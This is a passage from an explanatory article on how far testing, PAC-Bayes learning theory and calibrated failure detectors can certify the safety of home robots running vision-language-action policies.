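Leaving out one starting position removed the benefit completely. The simulator correctly predicted that the fourth position was harder, but not which objects would cause trouble in the other three. Running more simulations stops helping beyond a certain point because it does not reduce the uncertainty in the rectifier.

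The guarantee assumes that all the scenes come from the same distribution. The researchers could meet this condition only approximately, because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists. They took most of the simulated objects from a separate library and used their own 120 objects to represent the real world.

For rare failures, even an excellent simulator does little to reduce the real-world testing needed. If a robot never fails in a million simulated attempts, and the simulation matches reality in all 60 paired scenes, reality could still differ from the simulation in up to 4.9% of scenes, at 95% confidence. Every difference could be a real failure. Sixty real attempts without a failure would give the same limit without a simulator. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would still take about 3,000 real attempts.

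*Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines a simulator with the betting approach, so testers can also stop at any time. The examples so far use synthetic data.

### Looking for failures in generated video

A conventional simulator needs a 3D model of every object and equations for how it moves, so scissors, cloth and people are laborious to add. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) instead used Veo, Google's video generator. They trained it further on robot recordings to generate the pictures that should follow from the current camera pictures and the robot's planned movements. The policy then responds to the generated pictures as it would to real ones.

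The researchers used the simulator to predict how well eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy would perform on five tasks, and checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real attempts. The predicted success rates ranked the versions almost correctly but were too low. The researchers also used an image editor to add unfamiliar objects and backgrounds to the simulator's starting image. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that extra objects on the table would affect success least and an unfamiliar object to pick up would affect it most. Its predicted success rates under these changes had a correlation of 0.86 with the real ones.

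Generated video also lets testers search for dangerous behaviour, which Choromanski and colleagues call red teaming, without endangering anybody. An earlier method, predictive red teaming, edits a picture of an ordinary scene and estimates whether the policy will struggle based only on how unusual the edited picture looks. With Veo, testers can watch a generated video of the whole attempt. In one video, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" while a person's hand was nearby, and the gripper went for the block and touched the hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. The researchers reproduced both failures on a real robot, using props.

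A reproduced failure proves that the robot can fail in that way, and the developers can start work on it. But a search that finds no failures does not give a failure rate, because the testers picked scenes for their hazards and not for how often they occur in homes. The simulator can also miss failures. It sometimes generates objects out of nowhere, has difficulty with contact between small objects, and covers only eight seconds at a time, while an attempt at clearing a table may last ten minutes. Its low predicted success rates do not provide a safety margin either, because a simulator can underestimate how often the robot succeeds and still fail to show a glass breaking.

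### Homes that nobody sampled

These bounds apply only to the conditions the testers sampled. Vincent and colleagues tested a policy that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. With unfamiliar objects on the table, none of them red, it succeeded in 38 of 50 attempts, which gives a lower bound of 64.1% at 95% confidence. With another red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50, which gives a lower bound of 3.5%. Both bounds are correct, but only the second applies for a buyer whose robot will work with other red objects in view.

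People are also poor at guessing which differences matter. Vincent and colleagues changed the colours in five simulated tasks. A lime-green can on a beige floor made one policy perform much worse, while a blue cube made little difference to another, and there was no obvious reason why the effects differed. A tester therefore can't tell just by looking whether a customer's kitchen is similar enough to those in the test.

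Suppose that a share $q$ of the attempts in customers' homes involve situations the test could never have produced, and that the bound $p$ holds for the rest. The overall failure rate can then be as high as

$$(1-q)\,p + q.$$

With $p = 0.1\%$ and $q = 2\%$, this is about 2.1%, roughly 20 times the tested limit. More attempts in the same test kitchens reduce $p$ but leave $q$ unchanged.

Nobody knows $q$, because nobody knows the true distribution of homes and requests. A maker could record what its first customers ask for and draw its tests from that. This is probably the best sample available, but people who buy the first home robots may have tidier homes or fewer children than later customers. Requests also change as owners learn what the robot can do, and homes change too, for example when a baby starts to crawl. PAC-Bayes bounds, from learning theory, cover untested homes, but in their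 standard form they also require those homes to come from the same distribution as the homes in the data.

### After an update

A test result also applies only to the network tested. The two towel-folding policies came from the same training run, yet their success rates differed by 36 percentage points. Barreiros and colleagues note that their intervals describe individual trained networks and don't account for the randomness of training. Another network trained on the same data could do better or worse.

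Retesting is expensive enough that even careful researchers avoid it. After finishing their evaluations, the Toyota team found an error in how their software had scaled some of the training data. Repeating the real trials would have cost too much, so they checked the error's effect with a smaller experiment in simulation. Correcting it made little difference under ordinary conditions but improved the policy's performance when conditions changed.

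A maker that promises a failure rate of at most 0.1% on each of 100 tasks would need another 63,000 robot-hours of testing for every new version. That would take a fleet of 100 robots 26 days, working day and night. If the maker released an update every month, the fleet would spend almost all its time testing.

Testing one version after another until one passes also undermines the stated confidence. Suppose a maker tries 20 versions, each of which fails once in a thousand attempts. Each has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 attempts without a failure, so the chance that at least one of them passes is

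$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

The maker would have to divide the permitted error among the versions, as it does among the tasks, and make each test longer.

Even an update that makes the robot safer resets the count of test hours to zero. Suppose a robot scalds someone two million hours into a test, and the engineers retrain it to keep hot drinks away from people. The new version is probably safer, but it has no test record. The maker can release it anyway or keep selling the old version, which has a long record but a known fault.

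## Can learning theory bound performance in places and tasks never tested?

A test bound doesn't take into account how engineers trained the policy, so they have to start testing again after every update. Researchers use learning theory to try to derive a guarantee from the training itself. A policy that succeeds in 95% of its training kitchens may do worse in new ones, because some of what it learned may work only in the kitchens where it practised. Learning theory provides an upper bound on this drop in success rate.

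Roboticists have had the most success with a version of learning theory called PAC-Bayes, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2020) adapted it to robots, extending work that Majumdar first presented in 2018.

### Each environment is one data point

In PAC-Bayes control, a data point is an environment, where in image recognition it would be a photograph. The environment is everything outside the robot that affects an attempt, such as the positions of the obstacles or the shape and weight of the object to be grasped. Engineers need $N$ environments drawn independently from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$, but they don't need to know $\mathcal{D}$. They also need to be able to run the policy in each environment, usually in a simulator, and give the attempt a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a collision and 0 for a clear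 run.

Before looking at these environments, the engineers choose a probability distribution over policies, the prior $P_0$. Training then produces a second distribution, the posterior $P$, and the robot draws a policy at random from $P$ for each attempt. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$C_{\mathcal{D}}(P) \;\le\; C_S(P) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln\!\big(2\sqrt{N}/\delta\big)}{2N}}.$$

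Here $C_{\mathcal{D}}(P)$ is the average cost in new environments, $C_S(P)$ is the average cost in the $N$ training environments, and $\delta$ is the chance that the sample was unrepresentative enough to make the bound false. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far training has moved the distribution $P$ from the prior $P_0$. It is zero when they are the same and large when $P$ concentrates on policies that had little probability under $P_0$.

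The KL term is there because a policy can fit the training environments by luck, and luck has more scope when there are more policies to choose from. If the prior divides its probability equally among 50 policies, the KL can never exceed $\ln 50$, or about 3.9, even if training settles on a single one. For a neural network, engineers usually put a bell curve around each weight. If all the curves have the same width $\sigma$ before and after training, and training moves the centre of curve $i$ from $\mu_{0,i}$ to $\mu_i$, then

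$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) = \sum_i \frac{(\mu_i - \mu_{0,i})^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The bound holds for every $P$ at once, so engineers can train the policy by minimising the right-hand side. This can also improve the policy. When Majumdar and colleagues trained a grasping network this way, it picked up 82% of new objects, compared with 78% for an identical network trained only to reduce its training loss.

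### Results for small policies

Later work mostly looked for better priors, since training has to change a good prior less. Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, started from human demonstrations. They trained a network to imitate an expert, using a list of five or ten numbers to select among the expert's different ways of doing the task, such as where on the rim to grasp a mug. They then froze the network and tuned only the distribution over those numbers, using new environments.

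Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives*, used one part of the environments to train a prior and the other to choose among policies drawn from it. Agarwal, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning*, trained the prior in artificial environments, with hollow cylinders in place of mugs. The table compares the guaranteed and measured average costs. Every guarantee holds with 99% confidence.

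| Task | $N$ | Guaranteed cost, at most | Measured in simulation | Measured on a real robot | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot avoids obstacles | 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% | – | Majumdar and colleagues |
| Arm grasps varied objects | 2,000 | 29.4% | 18.0% | – | Majumdar and colleagues |
| Drone avoids obstacles | 1,000 | 11.4% | – | 10% (20 flights) | Majumdar and colleagues |
| Arm grasps mugs | 500 | 7.0% | 1.6% | 1.3% (75 attempts) | Ren and colleagues |
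| Arm pushes a box, easier version | 1,000 | 11.2% | 6.3% | 13.3% (45 attempts) | Ren and colleagues |
| Robot crosses a furnished room | 1,000 | 25.9% | 20.1% | – | Ren and colleagues |
| Four-legged robot crosses slopes | 4,000 | 20.7% | 17.8% | – | Veer and Majumdar |
| Drone flies through a cluttered tunnel | 4,480 | 16.8% | 13.9% | – | Agarwal and colleagues |
| Arm grasps mugs, cylinder prior | 500 | 5.4% | – | 3.3% (30 attempts) | Agarwal and colleagues |

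These guarantees cover policies that work from camera or depth images, which are difficult to handle with classical safety proofs, and many of the guaranteed costs are close to the measured ones. The guarantees also improve with more data. For the wheeled robot, the guaranteed cost fell from 17.8% with 100 environments to 9.6% with 10,000. A better prior can partly make up for a shortage of environments. With 980 environments, Agarwal and colleagues guaranteed a cost of 20.9% for the tunnel drone, compared with 29.8% for the earlier method.

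The cost isn't always the failure rate. For the drone in the tunnel, it is the share of the planned flight left when the drone crashes, so a drone that always crashed 90% of the way through would have an average cost of only 10%.

The box-pushing result is the only one in which the real robot did worse than the guarantee. The training environments were simulated, so the theorem covers new simulated boxes but not real ones. Ren and colleagues suspect that imperfect depth images and small differences in how real boxes slide caused the gap, but with only 45 attempts, chance could also explain it.

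None of these policies takes instructions, and each does one task. They are also tiny. The tunnel drone's network has about 14,000 parameters, and the final stage of training compared only 50 versions of it.

### The same bound with five billion parameters

Suppose a maker has 1,000 training environments and wants 95% confidence. The KL then determines how much the bound adds to the training cost.

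| Evidence from 1,000 environments | Added to the measured cost |
|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes, KL of 0 | 0.06 |
| PAC-Bayes, KL of 50 | 0.17 |
| PAC-Bayes, KL of 10,000 | 2.2 |
| Held-out test | 0.04 |

The cost cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 2.2 is vacuous, meaning it holds even for a robot that fails every time. The last row covers a test in 1,000 environments that played no part in training. Nobody used those environments to choose the policy, so there is no KL term, and the bound adds only $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2N)}$.

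A KL of 10,000 is modest for a VLA. If training moves each of π0.7's five billion parameters by a hundredth of $\sigma$, the KL is 250,000 and the bound adds more than 11. Engineers could choose a larger $\sigma$, but the robot would have to work with random noise of that size in every parameter.

The bound also needs many training environments when failures have to be rare. PAC-Bayes has a tighter form for low failure rates, which Majumdar and colleagues use for their reported results. Even with that form, bounding the failure rate at 0.1% takes about 59,000 environments if the KL is 50 and no training attempt fails. A held-out test needs 2,995 attempts without a failure. PAC-Bayes therefore makes most sense when environments are so scarce that setting some aside for testing would noticeably harm training.

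The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, however, which offers a way round the problem. A maker could train a VLA on other data, save 50 versions, and use the 1,000 environments only to choose among them. The KL would be at most 3.9 and the bound would add about 0.07, whatever the size of the network. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) makes the general point that a prior built from earlier tasks tightens the bound. But choosing among saved versions this way is very nearly an ordinary test, because all the evidence comes from running finished policies in 1,000 environments and none from the millions of examples used to train the VLA.

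### Fitting the training into a kilobyte

Another approach is to compress the trained network. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) replaced the KL with the number of bits needed to describe the network in a code fixed beforehand. Few networks have short descriptions, so choosing among them also limits how much of a good score could be due to luck. This gave the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models, including some with more than 800 million parameters.

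Lotfi and colleagues relied partly on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a large table of weights fixed and learns a correction to it. The correction is the product of two much thinner tables, whose width is called the rank. LoRA alone did not compress the model enough to give a useful bound on how often it predicts the wrong next token, so they restricted the correction further.

Zhu, Alur and Kang, in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (July 2026), obtained similar bounds for a language model with four billion parameters, about the size of π0.7. They needed to compress only the changes made during fine-tuning, because the original model was fixed. They first fine-tuned the model with an ordinary LoRA correction, then trained a far smaller correction to reproduce its behaviour, and rounded each number in the smaller correction to one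 of five values. This correction was on average 14,796 times more compressible and kept 84% to 97% of the accuracy. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was only 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy. With ordinary LoRA on the same model, the bound was vacuous.

This success depended on having between about 440,000 and 2.5 million training problems in each subject. The size of the penalty in Zhu and colleagues' results implies that the compressed changes took up roughly a kilobyte. With a VLA correction of that size, the policy would have to attempt its task in at least 285,000 environments to bring the penalty down to ten percentage points. With only 1,000 environments, the correction would have to fit into about 15 bits, or roughly two letters of text, to reach the same penalty.

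VLAs may also be harder to compress than language models. *On the Efficiency of LoRA Fine-Tuning for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) recommends low-rank corrections for the language and action parts but full retraining for the part that processes images, because a factory workspace looks so different from the pictures that part was trained on. *Adaptive Capacity Allocation for Vision Language Action Fine-tuning* (2026) found that adapting a VLA to an unfamiliar robot takes corrections of much higher rank than fine-tuning a language model.

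*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports more optimistic results, with non-vacuous bounds for ordinary LoRA on language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. But these bounds apply to individual tokens, and the equivalent for a robot would apply to its next action, not the whole attempt. There seems to be no published PAC-Bayes bound of either kind for a VLA.

### From one wrong action to a failed task

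Developers already have the data for a bound on the next action, because they can compare predicted actions with thousands of hours of recorded ones without running a robot. Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning*, warn that successive moments in a recording are not independent data points. Even a perfect bound on the next action would apply only in the situations that the human demonstrators got into.

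Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this gap in 2010. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, as long as it is in a state the expert might have reached. Its first mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went, and in the worst case it then gets every remaining step wrong. Over a task of $T$ steps, the expected number of mistakes is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2},$$

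which grows with the square of the task's length. A robot that makes a decision every half second makes 1,200 of them in ten minutes. With an error rate of one in 1,000, the formula allows about 720 mistakes. If the robot always recovered within five decisions, the expected number would be at most six. The accuracy on recorded data is the same in both cases, so a maker can't tell from that figure which kind of robot it has.

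In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner's policy runs, an expert labels the states it reaches with the correct actions, and those examples go into the next round of training. If the expert can recover from any single mistake with little added error, the learner's error grows only in proportion to $T$. Ren and colleagues call DAgger a promising addition to their method. Training a home robot this way means letting an unfinished policy make mistakes, which is easy in a simulator but risky around people.

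Imitation can avoid the quadratic growth even without an expert on hand. Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra proved in 2024 that maximising the probability of the recorded actions, the basic recipe for VLAs, can achieve linear growth when the expert is deterministic. If the reward for the whole task is limited, as when an attempt either succeeds or fails, the growth can disappear. Their analysis assumes that the network can represent the expert's behaviour. It also measures error over whole demonstrations, so a longer task may still be harder to learn.

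For robots that choose continuous movements, Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie showed in 2025 that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physics naturally damps small disturbances. This applies to smooth policies that always respond to the same state with the same action. It need not hold for policies that output chunks of actions or sample actions at random, which may help explain why VLAs work as well as they do. But this doesn't guarantee that their error stays small, and nobody has computed a useful limit for a particular VLA this way.

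PAC-Bayes control avoids this problem because it measures performance over complete attempts, which already includes the effect of any mistakes that build up. However, the policy has to make those attempts. Recordings alone can therefore give a maker plenty of data about single actions, but not a direct bound on finished tasks.

### Requests that nobody listed

All the PAC-Bayes results so far apply to new environments drawn from the same distribution as the training environments. They cover an untested kitchen only if it could just as well have been in the training sample.

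Majumdar and colleagues relax this condition. Their extended bound covers any new distribution $\mathcal{D}'$ whose divergence from the old one, $\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{D}'\,\|\,\mathcal{D})$, is below a known limit. In their example, the obstacles' average radius increased from about 49 to 60 cm. With 5,000 training environments, the bound guaranteed a cost of at most 19.7%, while the measured cost was 8.2%. The ordinary bound, with the obstacles unchanged, was 7.0%.

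The researchers could calculate the divergence because they had designed both distributions. A robot's maker would have to guess it for real homes. If $\mathcal{D}'$ includes anything that $\mathcal{D}$ could never produce, such as a new kind of request, the divergence is infinite and the extended bound is useless, however rarely that request occurs.

No theorem can rule out constant failure on a new task using only a policy's results on other tasks. Suppose the training environments cover 200 household tasks but not ironing, and two policies behave identically on all 200. When asked to iron, one does it properly and the other leaves the hot iron face down on the shirt. Their training results are the same, so a bound based only on those results must give both policies the same limit on how often they fail at ironing. That limit has to hold for the second policy, so it must allow for failure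 every time. Training on another 200 tasks doesn't help unless ironing is among them.

A maker could argue that it needs no list of tasks if it treats each recorded customer request, together with the home it came from, as an environment. Ironing would then be in the distribution even if nobody asked for it during sampling, and the bound would cover it as part of the average.

But a low average failure rate can hide failures on unusual requests. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next request is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of requests. If 80 of 1,000 recorded requests are each the only one of their kind, about 8% of future requests will be of kinds not in the sample. A robot that failed at all of these and succeeded at everything else would have an average failure rate of about 8%. The bound would be correct but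 of little use to an owner who wants something unusual.

Policies transfer some skills, as π0.7 did with laundry. The policy that misuses the iron is possible, but broad training may make it unlikely. To guarantee this, a maker would need to assume that similar requests carry similar risks, as a tester does when pooling cups and mugs. But similar wording and movements are a poor guide to risk. "Heat the soup in the bowl" and "heat the soup in the tin" differ by one word and call for almost the same movements, but heating the tin in a microwave may start a fire.

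## Can the robot tell in time that it is about to fail?

No bound from learning theory covers the day an owner first asks a robot to iron a shirt. A maker could still offer a weaker promise that may be easier to keep: the robot may fail, but it will notice in time and stop or ask for help. Suppose the robot fails in a share $p$ of its attempts, and its failure detector misses a share $m$ of those failures. Then the share of attempts that go wrong without warning is

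$$p \times m.$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $m = 5\%$, this is one attempt in 2,000. Without a detector, the policy would have to fail one-twentieth as often to reach that figure.

Researchers at Princeton and Google presented an influential early version of this idea, KnowNo, in 2023. A language model proposes several next steps, and KnowNo keeps every step whose confidence exceeds a calibrated threshold. The robot acts if only one step is left and asks a person if more than one is, perhaps because "the bowl" could mean the plastic bowl or the metal one. A VLA outputs movements instead of a list of options, so a failure detector has to use other signs of trouble. Most detectors give each moment of an attempt a failure score and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

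### Setting the alarm with 99 attempts

The threshold usually comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that works for any distribution of scores. For example, a maker might accept false alarms in 5% of successful attempts and have recorded 99 successes that were not used to train the detector.

1. Find the highest score in each of the 99 attempts.
2. Sort these 99 scores from lowest to highest.
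3. Make the 95th score the alarm threshold.
4. When the robot is working, raise the alarm as soon as its score exceeds the threshold.

Now take one more attempt that will succeed. If it is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that every ordering of the 100 attempts is equally likely, its highest score can have any rank from 1 to 100 with equal probability. It sets off the alarm only if it ranks 96th or higher, which has a probability of 5%. In general, with $n$ successes and a permitted false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score with rank

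$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

A 5% limit needs at least 19 successes. With fewer, $k$ is larger than $n$, and the only valid threshold is one that the score never reaches.

This procedure limits false alarms but not missed failures, as Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*. A detector that never raises an alarm satisfies it perfectly. To limit missed failures, the maker has to calibrate on failures instead. With 99 failed attempts, the threshold would be the fifth-lowest of their highest scores, and a new failure would stay below it 5% of the time. The two procedures therefore bound different things:

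$$\text{successes: } \Pr[\text{alarm} \mid \text{success}] \le 5\%, \qquad \text{failures: } \Pr[\text{no alarm} \mid \text{failure}] \le 5\%.$$

One threshold can both catch failures and avoid false alarms only if the detector separates failures from successes well enough. To make the alarm useful, the maker should also count only scores from before each failure.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the maker might have collected. About one in 40 sets of size 99 gives a threshold with an actual false-alarm rate above 10%, and the maker can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

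### Reading the policy's internal features

A policy can move smoothly and confidently towards the wrong object. This kind of mistake accounted for 37% of the failures in one of Podolinsky and colleagues' simulated benchmarks. *SAFE* (2025), which Gu, Ju and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, therefore uses values from inside the policy's network. A small second network takes the numbers in a VLA's last layer, just before the VLA turns them into actions, and outputs the failure score in less than a millisecond.

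The second network learns from successful and failed attempts at several tasks. Gu and colleagues tested it on tasks it had not been trained on. The table gives the probability, in percent, that the detector scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 50.

| Policy and setting | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated household tasks | 72.7 | 73.5 |
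| π0-FAST, simulated household tasks | 90.1 | 80.4 |
| π0, simulated household tasks | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| A reproduction of π0, other simulated tasks | 89.5 | 84.8 |
| π0-FAST, real robot arm | 86.8 | 64.2 |

The simulated results, which average 78 on new tasks, are good evidence that failures at different tasks have something in common inside the network. The real-robot result, from 13 tasks with 30 successes and 30 failures each, is much weaker. Gu and colleagues suspect that these failures were too varied to look alike.

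To measure warning time, people watched recordings of the failures and marked when they would have taken over. In simulation, SAFE could raise the alarm before that point. With π0-FAST, it flagged 40% of the failures just after the first time step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so the detector was probably responding to difficult scenes or instructions rather than mistakes. In one of the real-robot examples, the alarm came only after an object had slipped out of the gripper, which would be too late to protect something fragile.

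Podolinsky and colleagues think SAFE's training is partly responsible for late alarms. It labels every moment of a failed attempt as failing, so the detector also learns what a robot looks like after it has failed. They trained a similar detector, VLA-TuG, only on the moments before failure. For skills absent from training, it caught 39% of failures by the time they began, compared with 30% for a version of SAFE, averaged over false-alarm rates up to 40%. On new tasks with a real robot, the figures were 26% and 25%.

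Both detectors learn to predict whether the robot will finish its task, not whether it will do harm. In the SAFESTAGE tests, 71% of finished attempts broke a safety requirement. SAFE would label all of those attempts as successes, and a maker who calibrated on them would set the threshold so that the alarm stays silent in most attempts like them.

### When two copies disagree

Another approach measures the policy's uncertainty and needs no recordings of failures. The uncertainty that matters comes from too little training, and statisticians call it epistemic. Other uncertainty can be harmless. For example, if a mug can be grasped equally well from the left or the right, a good policy will sometimes do one and sometimes the other.

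Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, estimate a policy's uncertainty by comparing two copies of it. Both copies start from the same pretrained network and continue training on the same data in a different order. They should have learned much the same thing where the data were plentiful, but they may differ where the data were sparse.

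The method works on policies that refine random noise into a chunk of actions. At each of $K$ refinement steps, both copies receive the same unfinished chunk $x_k$ and the same observation $o$, and the method compares the changes they propose, $v_1$ and $v_2$:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{s_k}{1-s_k}\,\big\lVert v_1(x_k,o) - v_2(x_k,o)\big\rVert^2, \qquad s_k = \frac{k}{K}.$$

The weight $s_k/(1-s_k)$ rises from 0 at the start, when the chunk is pure noise, to 1 halfway through and 9 at the last of ten steps. Römer and colleagues chose it because the average of this sum over random starting noise then approaches the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two copies' action distributions as the steps become smaller and more numerous.

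The alarm was calibrated on successes and tested on a simulated pushing task, simulated household tasks with altered scenes, and three real tasks with unfamiliar objects in the background. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that set off no alarm, was 72%, compared with 64% for the best earlier method. On the real robot, the second copy made each decision take about 1.5 times as long. Using four copies raised accuracy there from 73% to 78% but took 2.5 times as long as the policy alone.

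Even at 78%, the robot would miss many failures or interrupt many attempts that would have succeeded. Two copies of one pretrained network can also share a mistake. If neither has learned that a sealed tin is dangerous in a microwave, their outputs may agree completely on putting it there.

### A black rectangle over the camera image

Visual changes are a natural test for a failure detector because a policy may start well and go wrong later. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, and OpenVLA's success rate on five simulated tasks fell from 57% to 17%. They fitted a very simple classifier to the network's internal activity to identify roughly the last 15 steps before each failure.

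Within failed attempts, the classifier ranked a step from this period above an earlier one 97.2% of the time. Ranking steps by how much OpenVLA's actions varied when the image shifted slightly was no better than guessing, at 49.6%. When the researchers shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the same classifier scored 68.9%.

Mahato and Ren fitted and tested the classifier on attempts with the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the 97.2% doesn't measure prediction in new situations. They say the result shows only that the information is present in the network. The classifier was also a poor alarm. With the threshold set at the 95th percentile of scores from attempts with unaltered images, it gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per attempt on those same attempts. Some of those attempts may have been heading for failure, but a robot that stopped at every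 warning would rarely finish a task.

A 5% limit on alarms at single steps still allows 15 alarms in an attempt of 300 steps. The conformal procedure avoids this problem by using the highest score in each attempt.

### A new home breaks the guarantee

All these guarantees assume that attempts in the customer's home are exchangeable with those in the calibration set. A new kitchen, a new task or a toddler who has just learned to walk breaks that assumption. On new tasks, SAFE's false-alarm rate stayed roughly within its limit in two of five settings and exceeded it in the other three.

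Podolinsky and colleagues measured how much the guarantee weakens. They used Learn-then-Test, which checks candidate thresholds against successes and failures. It accepts a threshold only if, with 90% confidence, the threshold keeps false alarms within a limit and catches a minimum share of failures by the time they begin. If no threshold qualifies, the method returns none. The table shows the strongest pairs of limits that the method could certify in at least half of 14 runs with the policy GR00T N1.7, and the average rates measured in those runs.

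| False alarms, at most | Failures caught early, at least | Familiar tasks, measured | New tasks, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None certified | – | – |
| 15% | 15% | 5.3% false alarms, 39.2% caught | 9.8% false alarms, 27.1% caught |
| 20% | 35% | 10.4% false alarms, 58.1% caught | 15.5% false alarms, 37.0% caught |
| 30% | 45% | 15.2% false alarms, 68.2% caught | 24.5% false alarms, 50.6% caught |

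Every certified limit held on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the 20% limit on false alarms held in 71% of the certified runs, and the 35% minimum for early detection held in 57%. Ordinary conformal prediction did worse, and with a 20% limit its false-alarm rate averaged 19.2% on familiar tasks and 37.2% on new ones.

Even the valid guarantees are modest. If a robot fails in 1% of its attempts and its detector catches at least 35% of those failures early, up to 0.65% of attempts can still fail without a timely warning.

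A maker can include some of the changes it expects in the calibration data, but this doesn't cover changes it didn't anticipate. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added attempts with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to SAFE's training and calibration data. On a real robot running π0, this raised the F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54. F1 is high only when a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are real. Raising an alarm on every attempt would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the attempts failed.

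Another option is to withdraw the guarantee whenever the robot encounters something unfamiliar. But unfamiliarity is hard to recognise, or even define, for a model trained on the internet, and Sinha and colleagues add that developers rarely have access to the data behind a pretrained backbone. Unfamiliarity is also a poor sign of failure, because a generalist policy is supposed to cope with new things. In Römer and colleagues' tests, two detectors that look for unusual images raised false alarms in 42% and 46% of successful attempts, compared with 19% for the method based on two copies.

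### Reliable on average, useless at the stove

If the calibration attempts cover many tasks, the guarantee, like an average success rate, can hide poor performance on some of them. A detector that misses 5% of all failures might miss every failure of one kind, such as a pan left on a lit stove.

*VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two failure detectors because each worked well on some of its six real tasks but not on others. It raises an alarm if either detector does, so their false-alarm rates can add up. If each detector's rate is limited to 5%, the combined rate is only guaranteed to be at most 10%.

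The maker could calibrate each task separately, as Römer and colleagues did with 10 or 20 successes per task. Ten successes are too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 9%. Limiting missed failures to 5% takes at least 19 failures per task, and these become harder to collect as the robot improves. A robot that fails once in 100 attempts needs about 1,900 attempts to produce 19 failures, or 380,000 attempts for 200 tasks. Engineers could provoke failures, but those might not resemble the ones that happen in homes. The maker would also have no calibration data for a request that nobody anticipated.

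### Is stopping safe?

Unlike a safety filter, which replaces the robot's action, a failure detector only raises an alarm. Something else has to decide what the robot does next, and the usual choice is to stop. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) proposes ending attempts that are unlikely to succeed, to avoid damage. Stopping is sensible for an arm moving a toy vegetable across a table.

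Stopping is less sensible for a robot that has just lifted a pan of hot oil off the stove. If the robot freezes, it is left holding the pan, and the oil stays dangerous for many minutes. To make this safe, it has to find a clear, heatproof surface and put the pan down without spilling, which takes the same vision and dexterity that the detector has just flagged as unreliable.

A two-legged robot in mid-step can't simply stop either, because its weight is already moving past the foot it is standing on. In the simplest model of walking, a robot that moves forward at speed $v$ with its centre of mass at height $h$ comes to rest only if it puts its next foot down a distance

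$$v\sqrt{h/g}$$

ahead of its centre of mass, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 0.8 m/s and a height of 0.9 m, this is 24 cm. The robot has to complete a well-placed step before it can stand still, and if the alarm cuts power to the motors, it falls.

An alarm is in time only if it leaves long enough to carry out a safe response. The published measures don't require this. Podolinsky and colleagues count an alarm as early if it comes no later than the failure, so an alarm at the moment a glass slips would qualify. A glass that falls from 75 cm reaches the floor in 0.39 seconds, slightly less than the 0.4 seconds between the detector's score updates in their simulations.

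A better alarm would also indicate what is going wrong. VLA-TuG predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp or the wrong target, so that the robot can choose between stopping, retrying and calling a person. On new real-robot tasks, its first guess was only 8% more accurate than always naming the most common type. In demonstrations, the researchers paused the policy after an alarm, moved the gripper towards the right place and let the policy continue. The policy then recovered from a dropped bowl in simulation and a missed grasp on a real robot, but the researchers did not measure how often this works.

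Mahato and Ren suggest that an alarm could switch control to a separate stopping policy that engineers have already validated. For a wheeled robot in an empty corridor, this policy may only need to apply the brakes. A home robot's stopping policy would have to end any task safely from any point at which the alarm might sound, and the maker would need a guarantee for that policy too.

### Too many calls for help

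The robot could ask a person what to do. Whether anyone will put up with this depends on how many of the alarms are real. If the robot fails in a share $p$ of attempts, at most a share $\alpha$ of successes set off the alarm, and at least a share $\beta$ of failures do, then

$$\Pr[\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}] \ge \frac{p\,\beta}{p\,\beta + (1-p)\,\alpha}.$$

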